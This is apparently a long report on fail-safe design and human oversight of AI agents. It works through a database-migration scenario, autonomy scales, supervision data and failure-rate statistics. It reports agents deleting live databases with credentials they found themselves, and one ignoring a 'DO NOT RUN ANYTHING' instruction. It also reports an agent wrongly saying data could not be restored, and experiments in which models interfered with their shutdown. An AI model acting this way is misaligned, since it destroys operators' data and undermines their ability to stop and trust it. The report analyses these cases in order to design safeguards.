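IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design for autonomous systems in general, so it is the robotics-era standard most likely to apply to an agent. IEEE's project authorisation, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), justified the work on the grounds that systems that keep operating after a malfunction can harm people. The standard was to give developers clear criteria for ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations in a safe and consistent manner". It was also to include procedures for measuring and certifying how well a system fails, "on a scale from weak to strong", with instructions for improving a poor result.

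IEEE published the standard in July 2024. It sets a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. Ken Wallace, who chairs the IEEE working group, describes it as a requirement-based framework. The scope in IEEE's catalogue no longer mentions the scale, so a product that conforms to the standard may not come with a grade. Grading would suit agents well, because two agents that stop equally fast can still differ in how safely they fail. An agent whose deletions can all be undone for a month fails much more safely than one whose deletions are final.

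*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021) lists stress from the surroundings, worn components, and the system's inadequate model of its environment as causes of failure that the design has to handle. Software doesn't wear out, but an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy does have an inadequate model of its environment.

P7009.1, an extension to IEEE 7009 titled *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, has been in development since November 2024. It covers interventions when a system in operation behaves anomalously. These interventions would be part of a safety management system, meaning an organisation's standing arrangements for overseeing safety. The working group's search terms for relevant literature include near misses, root cause analysis and learning from incidents, which suggests that the extension will focus more on the operator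 than IEEE 7009 does.

That would help a company that runs agents, but somebody first has to notice the anomaly. It is easy to see that a robot arm has swung outside its cell. It is harder to notice that an agent is damaging records as it copies them, because it makes the same kinds of tool call as an agent that copies them correctly.

### A migration halted halfway

Suppose the rental company has bought a new customer database and asks the operations agent to move all 4,000 records into it. The agent works in batches of 100. For each batch it copies the records, deletes the originals and emails the customers a link to their new account page. During the 21st batch, an employee notices that account numbers in the new database have lost their leading zeros, and presses stop.

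By then the agent has finished 20 batches. It has also copied all 100 records of the 21st batch and deleted 60 of the originals. So 2,060 records exist only in the new database, 40 exist in both, and 1,900 exist only in the old one.

| Response | Where the records end up | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 2,060 in the new database, 40 in both, 1,900 in the old | An invoicing program that reads the old database skips 2,060 customers, and one that reads both bills 40 customers twice |
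| Finish the batch, then stop | 2,100 in the new database, 1,900 in the old | The agent deletes 40 more correct originals and emails 100 more customers about accounts with wrong numbers |
| Undo the whole job | 4,000 in the old database | Changes that customers made on the new page disappear, and 2,000 emails link to empty accounts |

The best choice depends on why the employee pressed stop. If the company only needs the computer for something more urgent, the agent should finish the batch, because that leaves no duplicates. If the agent is copying incorrectly, finishing makes things worse. If a planted instruction has taken control of the agent, the company should stop it at once, even though that leaves the work in disorder. BSI's motorway car and urban shuttle also stop differently for different reasons, but both end up stationary. The agent's three end states have little in common, and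 somebody has to clean up after each.

To undo the job, the company needs a backup from before it began, because copying the records back from the new database would also copy the damaged account numbers. If a dozen customers have changed their addresses since the backup, an employee has to merge those changes by hand. The agent is poorly suited to this task because it has just damaged 2,100 records. Databases can group changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. This works well within one database but is much harder across two, and a transaction can't recall an email that has already been sent.

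The company would do better to plan the job so that stopping halfway is harmless, leaving the steps that are hard to undo until after the checks. The agent copies all the records and deletes none. An ordinary program then compares the two databases and finds the missing zeros. Once the databases match, a manager approves the switch to the new one, the emails go out, and the old database stays untouched for another month. If anyone stops the agent during the copying, the company carries on with the old database.

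Database engineers worked this way long before agents existed, but the method protects the rental company only if somebody plans the job. An employee who types "move our customers to the new database" gets whatever order of steps the model produces. An agent therefore has a safe state only for jobs that someone has designed to have one. This supports the engineers who want a defined context before deployment.

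Careful planning also helps with accidental stops, such as a lost connection to the AI developer's servers. Restarting the agent is also risky, because it may send the first 2,000 emails again unless the harness has recorded which batches are complete.

### What continues after a halt

When an employee presses stop, the harness stops calling the model and running its tool calls. Anything the agent has already started outside the harness can continue.

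In the original version of the migration, suppose the agent had used the command line that morning to schedule a nightly program that deletes any old record already copied to the new database. The employee stops the agent at 11 o'clock. At two the next morning, the program runs and deletes the 40 originals that the stop had saved. The program runs without the model, so switching off the model doesn't prevent the deletion.

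The agent may also have passed part of the work to another agent, which runs in its own harness and receives no signal that the job is over. Customers who received an email will act on it. A stored note that led to the mistake will turn up again in the context of a later job. The agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems, remain valid until someone cancels them. Until then, any program the agent wrote, or any attacker who has copied the credentials, can keep using them.

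A stop button that only ends the agent's loop is therefore equivalent to a category 2 stop, which brings a machine to rest but leaves its power on. Cancelling the agent's credentials corresponds to cutting the power, and wenglor's rule against category 2 stops in dangerous situations makes sense for agents too.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, appeared the next day. According to the account, the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token, a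 string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send Railway, the company's cloud provider, a command to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, but it also worked for every other operation, including deletion. Railway's system required no confirmation. It stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

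Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

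Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but Railway didn't make the choice obvious. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), Crane also admitted that keeping a key to the live system on a company computer was a mistake. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. PC Gamer took this to mean that the agent had known it was breaking them, but an explanation written afterwards can't establish that. The episode does show that written rules against destructive commands failed to prevent one.

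A stop button would not have helped here, because a single command did all the damage. Even a longer run of commands leaves little time to react. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that another programming agent, Claude Code, deleted files at that rate. A person who needed ten seconds to notice the problem and press stop would lose about 4,700 files. An emergency stop is therefore a backup measure for agents, as it is for robots.

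Other companies recovered less. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, the founder of an online learning community, lost two and a half years of data when Claude Code deleted live systems and their backups during a server migration, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of it, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's next season (Landymore, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* put the loss at months of work.

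Press reports of disasters can't show how often agents delete data, but they suggest that recovery depends on what people set up beforehand. Vanlightly's *Remediation* makes the same point and recommends techniques from database design, such as logging every operation before carrying it out and keeping old versions of data instead of overwriting them.

The agent is also a bad source of advice about recovery. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database and told the user, Lemkin, that restoring it wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin then restored the data by hand.

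### Stopping without the model's cooperation

An employee who sees the operations agent going wrong may type "stop", but the model's next output may not follow that instruction. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

In some experiments, models have even interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down. Some researchers see this as an early sign that models can learn to resist being stopped, while others attribute it to conflicting instructions in the experiments. The dispute matters a great deal for predicting how future models will behave, but an engineer can design a stop without settling it. Either a resistant model or a confused one can defeat a stop that relies on its cooperation, so the stop must not depend on the model.

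Nuclear engineers apply the same principle to robots. In another case study by Farrell and colleagues, a safety system monitors a robot that inspects radioactive areas, and this system must be physically separate from the robot's controls and independent of them. For the operations agent, the stop should run on a different computer from the one where the agent runs commands. Otherwise, the agent could disable it with an ordinary command, perhaps while clearing up programs that looked unnecessary.

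### What a stop requirement for agents would have to cover

If the only requirement is that "the operator can halt the agent at any time," an agent would pass even if its nightly program went on deleting records after the agent was halted. The migration and the PocketOS case suggest a longer list of requirements. Each one needs a test, because otherwise a company may discover during an emergency that its stop mechanism doesn't work.

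| Part of the requirement | What the company has to provide | A test for the operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A stop that works whatever the model outputs | Press stop during a run of tool calls and check that no further call gets through |
| Access | Cancellation of every credential within the agent's reach, in a stated time | Try each credential from another computer after the stop |
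| Delegated and scheduled work | A record of everything the agent has started, and a way to end it | Let the agent schedule a nightly program, stop the agent, and see whether the program runs |
| Checkpoints | Points where the job can stop with its data consistent, and a record of the last one reached | Halt a trial migration at random moments and look for missing or duplicate records |
| Reversal | For each permitted action, a way to undo it, a deadline and a responsible person | Delete a test customer and have an employee restore it without the agent |
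| Approval | A list of actions that nobody can undo, each with a person who must agree beforehand | Have the agent attempt one and check that it can't supply the approval itself |

Cancelling an agent's access is difficult because the agent may use credentials it was never given. PocketOS's agent deleted the database with such a token, so a list of the agent's official credentials would have missed that token. A company has to search for every key the agent could find, or keep the agent on a computer that holds only the keys meant for it. The agent also needs its own account. If it shares an employee's login, cancelling the login locks out the employee, who may be the person trying to repair the damage.

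The company needs two kinds of stop, much as a machine may need both category 0 and category 1. An immediate stop cancels the agent's access and leaves the data as it is. An orderly stop lets the agent reach its next checkpoint and then cancels access. A malfunctioning agent may never reach the checkpoint, so the orderly stop should have a time limit, after which the immediate stop takes over. Whoever plans a job should decide in advance which stop it needs and write that down, because an employee in a hurry may not know.

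Crane argues that destructive operations should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a code sent to a person's phone. That makes sense for the few steps that nobody can reverse, like sending the 4,000 emails at the end of the migration. If every step required it, employees would be approving requests all day and would soon stop reading them.

A delay like Railway's is less of a burden because it makes a deletion reversible without anyone having to approve it. The data has to remain stored during the delay, which is awkward when a customer has asked the company to erase it, and somebody has to notice the mistake before the time runs out. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. A 48-hour delay starting then would end on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen.

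## Do levels of autonomy and human takeover carry over?

A stop button or a delayed deletion helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. In a car, it has to be clear who is responsible for noticing. If the driver relies on the car to monitor the road, and the car's designers relied on the driver, nobody is monitoring it. The SAE levels of driving automation specify who is responsible in cars, and several groups of researchers have proposed similar levels for agents.

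### What the SAE levels allocate

SAE International's *Automated Driving*, an early summary of the levels, says they are meant partly to clarify what role, if any, the driver has while a system is engaged. The table shows how the levels divide the work.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system can't continue | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
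| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Within an ODD |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Within an ODD |
| 3 | System | System | A person, after an alert or an obvious malfunction | Within an ODD |
| 4 | System | System | System | Within an ODD |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

The most important step is from level 2 to level 3, where the duty to watch passes from the driver to the system. The levels only describe a division of labour, though people often read them as a ranking of danger. A truck that crosses a port at walking pace and a taxi that drives itself through a city at night can both be level 4. SAE states in the September 2026 edition of J3016 that the document is not a safety standard.

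SAE assigns a level to the feature in use rather than to the car, so the same car can be at level 1 on a country road, with only its cruise control on, and at level 3 in a motorway traffic jam. SAE also defines each role by what a person is supposed to do under the system's design, whatever they actually do, so someone who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver.

SAE International's (2016) levels of driving automation exclude strategic decisions, such as whether, when and where to travel. This omission does little harm in a car, because a person picks the destination. But an agent given a broad request chooses many of its own intermediate goals. Nobody asked PocketOS's agent to delete a storage volume, and a scale that covers only how a system carries out a task would miss that kind of decision.

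### Doubts about single scales in robotics

Roboticists questioned single scales of autonomy long before language model agents existed. In 2005, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It scores a system separately on mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from a human operator, as Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) explain in *INSYTE*.

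The separation matters when comparing the palletising robot with the operations agent. The robot stacks cartons all day without asking anyone a question, while the agent may stop to ask which Halvorsen has moved. A scale of independence alone would rank the robot above the agent. ALFUS would also record that the robot's mission and environment are far simpler.

But ALFUS still depends on a fixed function, because an assessor can't score the complexity of the agent's mission until an employee types a request. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes NIST's definition of a fully autonomous system as one that accomplishes its mission "within a defined scope" without human intervention.

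In 2012, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy. Its reviewers thought levels drew attention to the machine, when success depended on how the machine and its operators worked together.

Porter and colleagues list further problems with autonomy levels. The car industry uses terms such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to get around regulatory uncertainty about the definition of level 3. Level 3 requires a person ready to take over in a car, but not in a ship under one maritime scheme. People can also mistake a low level of autonomy for low risk, even when the system works in surroundings that change so quickly that its operator struggles to keep it safe.

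### Four scales for agents

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) follows the standard for cars most closely. It adapts SAE's levels into a scale from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. At A.2, the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3, the agent does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.

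They add three more scales, for goal complexity, generality and efficacy. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3 for both. A single score could not show both differences.

The efficacy scale fits software badly, though. It distinguishes simulated environments, "mediated" ones where people turn the system's output into real effects, and physical ones where the system handles objects itself. An agent that deletes a car rental firm's bookings does real damage without handling an object or going through a person, so it doesn't properly belong in any of these categories.

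In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from what the agent is able to do. A very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a simple one that runs calculations unsupervised in the background has a lot.

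At level 2 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user can take over the agent's work at any moment. From level 3 up, the user may have no way to do that and can only pause the agent, comment and ask for changes. At level 4, the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5, the user has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. A person must therefore be able to take control of a level 3 car, but may have no way to take control of a level 3 agent.

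Cihon and colleagues read the agent's code instead of watching it work. This suits agents in one respect, because the harness is the part that an assessor can inspect. They score two attributes of impact (the actions available and the environment) and three of oversight (how the developer has arranged the agent's interactions, whether the agent has to consult a person, and whether people can see what it is doing), each on a three-grade scale. The code that determines whether the agent consults a person may be a single setting with the values "always", "terminate" and "never".

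They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents. Seven never had to consult the user, and eight could run their own code, which permits almost any action. The three raters agreed reasonably well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But their agreement on which actions were available was only 0.30, partly because developers add their own tools, which are hard to trace. This is a serious weakness because an agent's actions determine most of the harm it can do.

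Porter and colleagues designed INSYTE because they thought that advances in AI were outpacing the older frameworks. They score eight characteristics from 0 to 5:

- **system design**: underspecification (how far the system works without explicit rules) and adaptiveness
- **functionality**: breadth and depth
- **environment**: diversity and dynamism
- **operational independence**: from intervention and from oversight

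Separating intervention from oversight is especially useful for agents. A system may need hardly any help and still need frequent monitoring, for example because a law requires it. Under the published level descriptions, the palletising robot scores about 4 for independence from both intervention and oversight, since people clear an occasional jam and inspect the cell from time to time. The operations agent scores about 2 for intervention and 3 for oversight if it sometimes needs a question answered and an employee reads its report after each job. But the agent scores 5 on underspecification, breadth and environmental diversity, while the robot scores 2 or less on each.

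Eight scales with six levels each allow nearly 1.7 million patterns. Porter and colleagues give no characteristic priority over the others, so a company can describe its agent in detail and still not know whether to deploy it.

### One agent at several levels

Suppose the rental company's harness runs every permitted tool call without human approval. The model sometimes outputs a question when it is stuck, and an employee reads the report at the end. The middle column of the table shows the grades for that agent. The last column shows its grades after the company changes one setting to require an employee to approve every tool call.

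| Scale | Tool calls run without approval | An employee approves every tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | A.3 | A.2 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: efficacy, goal complexity, generality | 3, 4 and 3 | Unchanged |
| Feng and colleagues: user's role | Level 4, approver | Level 1 or 2 |
| Cihon and colleagues: consulting a person | Highest autonomy | Lowest autonomy |
| Cihon and colleagues: actions available | Highest autonomy | Unchanged |
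| Porter and colleagues: independence from intervention and oversight | 2 and 3 | 1 and 0 |
| Porter and colleagues: breadth | 5 | Unchanged |

The scales differ most in how they treat the agent's question to the employee. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3, the agent gets credit for asking, but an inspector using Cihon and colleagues' method would find no code that makes it wait for a person. The inspector's grade is better for safety purposes, because the model might guess next time instead of asking.

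The employee's role can also change several times within one job, even a very short one. In the Halvorsen case, which may take three minutes, the employee is an observer while doing something else as the agent searches the mailbox, and becomes a consultant when the agent asks which customer has moved. If the harness holds outgoing mail, the employee then approves the confirmation, or rewrites it as a collaborator would if the draft is clumsy.

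One remedy, based on SAE's rule about engaged features, is to assign a level to each kind of action rather than to the agent as a whole. Reading mail could be at the observer level and sending it at the approver level, but the harness has to enforce those levels. In a car, a button or an alert marks when the roles change. When an agent asks a question instead of guessing, the change comes from the model's output, and a manual could not have specified it in advance.

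A level is an even worse measure of risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a user's approval first. The first has a higher level, but if the approval takes one click, the two are about equally risky.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' autonomy level as one input among many. It also scores twelve dimensions of risk from 1 to 3, including whether people can undo the agent's actions and how sensitive its data is. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, so low scores on other dimensions can't offset a severe risk.

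That rule is sensible but blunt. Long-term memory alone scores 3, so the operations agent's stored notes put it in the top tier even if it can only correct addresses. A company with forty such agents would find most of them in the same tier as an agent that can empty the company's bank account. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue more generally that fixed levels and risk tiers are no longer enough on their own. They propose tracking decision authority, process autonomy and accountability as separate dimensions.

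### What a person sees when taking over

When a level 3 car alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over, they can look up and see most of what matters for the next few seconds, and any licensed driver knows how to interpret it.

An employee who takes over from the operations agent sees a short report or a long log, often after the job is finished. The report is quick to read, but the model wrote it, and "address updated, confirmation sent" would be true even if the agent had changed the wrong Halvorsen's record. The log is more reliable but takes much longer to read. A context of 20,000 tokens is roughly 15,000 words, which takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute. The company would need about four full-time employees to read the context behind just one step of each of thirty jobs a day.

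The employee may not get an alert, either, because no instrument detects a planted instruction or a misunderstood job. An employee who takes over a database migration during the 21st batch first has to work out where the records are, whereas the condition of the car is fairly obvious to a driver who brakes.

Users are often unsure when they need to step in. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when an agent needed a human to take over. Some also hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go. Most employees who supervise agents don't get the kind of lessons and test that drivers get before anyone relies on them to take over.

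### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic, which sells agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two Anthropic datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. The first covers whole sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that thousands of customers had built on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic could examine each call only in isolation. Claude did most of the classifying because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data themselves.

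By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the agent's work between two user messages), compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

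Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but other causes could produce the same numbers. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one without it counting as an interruption, so turning approvals off should raise the interruption count even if nobody watches more closely. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And with an interruption rate of 9 percent, we can't tell whether users were watching during the other 91 percent of turns.

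Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of cases. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show how many harmful actions users failed to catch. A safety assessor would want that number most, but Anthropic didn't measure it.

In the customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. The figure for the whole sample was 73 percent. These are all upper limits, because Claude sometimes labeled tool calls as having human involvement when they had none. A reassuringly small 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but that still comes to about 8,000 tool calls in the sample.

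Most turns in Claude Code were short enough to watch, with a median of around 45 seconds, but the longest were not. The 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. However, people who intervene less aren't necessarily neglecting the agent. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

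The agent's own questions are the closest thing in the data to a level 3 alert. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help, but their timing is up to the model, whereas a carmaker has to specify when the alert sounds. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. PocketOS's agent didn't ask, even though it had strong reasons to.

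Requiring users to approve each step also has problems. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a separate Anthropic figure that users approve 93 percent of permission requests. This doesn't prove that people click without reading, since a careful reviewer would approve just as many if 93 percent of the requests were fine. But Willison considers "confirmation fatigue" a real problem and doesn't expect safe behaviour from people who have to click "OK" every few steps. Feng and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent with its own aims could gradually lead a bored user to approve risky actions.

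Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and should look instead at whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. This conclusion suits Anthropic's interests because it sells agents, but it is probably still right about long jobs, where nobody will read the hundredth request as carefully as the first. The evidence for monitoring instead is weaker, because it comes mostly from programmers, who can test code by running it. An employee has no similar way to check whether a customer lives at a given address.

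The rental company could measure how well its supervision works by planting mistakes. If it slips 20 wrong address changes into a month's approvals and the employee catches 12, approval stops roughly 60 percent of that kind of error. With only 20 trials, the true rate could easily be 40 or 80 percent, but the company would still learn more from this test than from its approval rate.

### Dividing the duties by action

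SAE's central idea is to state which duties belong to the system and which to the person. This works for agents if the company divides the duties for each action and lets the person see as much of what the agent is doing as a driver sees of the road through a windscreen. For the operations agent's address changes, the division might look like this.

| Action | Who decides | What the person sees, and when | Who puts a mistake right |
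|---|---|---|---|
| Change an address when the search finds one customer | Agent | The employee who asked sees the customer's email beside the old and new records, the same day | That employee |
| Choose between two customers with the same name | Employee | Both records and the email, before any change | That employee |
| Make the first delivery to a new address | Dispatcher | The address change and a note of a phone call to the old number, before the van leaves | Dispatcher |
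| Run a newly written program on the command line | IT administrator | The program and a list of the files it can change, before it runs | IT administrator |

The harness has to enforce the second and fourth rows, and the dispatch system has to enforce the third row. The entries in the third column should come from the mailbox, the database and the program itself, not from the agent's account of them.

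The duties also have to fit into a working day. Comparing an email with two versions of a record takes about a minute, so checking thirty address changes a day takes half an hour. If the company later connects the agent to invoices and refunds, and the number of checks rises to three hundred, the same employee would need five hours a day and would probably stop checking long before anyone updated the table.

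## Can an agent be shown to fail rarely enough, alone or behind independent safeguards?

An employee can check thirty address changes a day but not three hundred, so a company that wants to give its agent more work has to know how often the agent makes mistakes when nobody checks its work. Functional safety engineers set numerical limits on failures, but only for the parts of a machine that protect people. The palletising robot's stacking program could misplace a carton every hour without exceeding those limits, as long as the gate switch still cut the power when the gate opened.

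### Targets for safety functions

IEC 61508 assigns a range of failure rates to each safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions that rarely have to act | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions that act often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
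| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

"Rarely" means no more than once a year, as with a relief valve on a tank. Operators open a robot cell's gate far more often than that, so the hourly figures apply to the gate switch. The integrator assesses the risk and chooses a higher level when the harm without the function would be more severe or more likely.

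These numbers apply to random hardware failures. A relay in the gate circuit wears out, and its manufacturer can test thousands and count how many stick. A programming error is in the software from the first day and causes the same failure every time the triggering input arrives. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and IEC 61508 deals with it through development methods such as code review, with stricter methods at higher levels. A team that has followed the SIL 3 methods has good reason to trust its software, but it hasn't measured a failure rate.

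An agent's mistakes have features of both random and systematic failures. The model's output is partly random, so the agent may choose the right Halvorsen nine times and the wrong one the tenth, and it makes sense to speak of a failure rate, as for a relay. But the tendency to choose wrongly comes from the model's parameters, which are the same in every copy. A thousand companies that use one model therefore share its weaknesses from the day they install it, whereas relays from one factory stick at different times. The usual methods against systematic failures rely on engineers reading the code, so they don't help much here, and testing is the remaining option.

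### How many tests a target takes

If *p* is the chance that the agent makes a harmful mistake in one job, the chance that it makes none in *n* jobs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a tester who sees no mistakes in *n* jobs, 3/*n* is the 95 percent upper bound on *p*. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty.

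To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the rental company therefore needs about 3,000 jobs without a harmful mistake, which is 100 days' work at thirty jobs a day. If one mistake occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs about 4,700 jobs. Targets for continuous functions take much longer to demonstrate. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, the threshold for SIL 3, takes about 30 million hours without one, or 3,400 years. This is why *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates.

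Software has one advantage over robots here because a company can run thousands of copies at once. Ten thousand copies would accumulate 30 million hours in 125 days. Individual tests are also fairly cheap. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a benchmark of 50 to 300 agent tasks at about 80 dollars. At that price, 3,000 tasks would cost between 800 and 4,800 dollars, and a large company could afford even the 300,000 tasks needed for a target failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

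But the calculation requires tests that resemble real use. If the company writes 100 requests and runs each of them 30 times, it has 3,000 runs but only 100 requests. It knows well how the agent handles those 100, but for a request it has never tried, the evidence supports a bound on the failure rate nearer 3 percent than 0.1 percent. Parallel copies make it easier to mistake repeated runs for new requests, because running more copies is much less work than thinking of new requests. Hong and colleagues had a language model play the users in their tests. That is a practical way to get more variety, but a simulated user may be clearer or more patient than a real one.

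The trials must also be statistically independent. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an agent's steps violate this assumption because each step depends on the text of earlier ones. A ten-step job should therefore count as one trial, not ten. Stored notes can link whole jobs in the same way, so a tester should either reset the agent's memory between runs or test long sequences of jobs and count each sequence as one trial.

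The model also has to stay the same. Bensalem and colleagues accept that anyone who updates or replaces it has to estimate the failure rates again from new runs. If the developer replaces the model every three months, a company that collects evidence from live work at thirty jobs a day will reach 3,000 jobs at about the time the model they tested is replaced. No bound of this kind covers an attacker who searches for a request that makes the agent fail, for example by planting instructions in an email.

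### Failure rates in agent tests

Agents did poorly in early safety tests. None of the sixteen agents covered by Agent-SafetyBench, a set of tests from December 2024, had a safety score above 60 percent. According to Bensalem and colleagues, the agents scored 68.4 percent on the content they produced but 30.4 percent on how they behaved.

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran more recent tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. They gave each agent written rules, such as not cancelling a flight the customer has already taken, and counted the runs in which a tool call broke a rule.

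| Test | Model | Tasks | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | GPT-4o | 50 | 52% |
| Airline bookings | GPT-5 | 50 | 20%, with another 10% unclear |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 100 | 21% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 300 | 23% |
| Medical records, with users who try to get a rule broken | GPT-5 | 50 | 62% |

None of these rates would meet even SIL 1's limit of one failure in ten. But they aren't estimates of how often an agent would fail in an office. Some of the airline customers were asking for things the rules forbid, and 10 failures in 50 tasks is consistent with a true rate from about 11 to 33 percent. Both models are older than the ones companies were buying in late 2026.

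Newer models do much better in some tests, but a short test with no failures is weaker evidence than it seems. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent and representative trials, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 3/129, or about 2.3 percent. The result is very good for a model, but the bound is still more than twenty times the 1-in-1,000 target.

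### When two checkers miss the same mistake

A company that can't show a low enough failure rate for one component can add another. Say the rental company has two more language models check every outgoing email, and each misses 1 percent of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent, of the bad emails. Adding the second checker would then cut the misses by a factor of 100.

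Real checkers share some causes of failure. Both may have been trained on the same text, or the email may leave out a fact that both need. Engineers account for this by splitting each checker's misses into a shared part, which gets past both, and a separate part, which gets past both only by coincidence. If each checker misses 1 percent of bad emails and a tenth of those misses are shared, 0.1 percent of bad emails get past both because of shared misses. The separate misses, 0.9 percent for each checker, coincide on only about 0.008 percent of bad emails (0.9 percent squared).

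| Share of each checker's misses with a common cause | Bad emails that pass both checkers | Out of 10,000 bad emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 |
| One in a hundred | 0.02% | 2 |
| A tenth | 0.11% | 11 |
| Six tenths | 0.60% | 60 |
| All | 1% | 100 |

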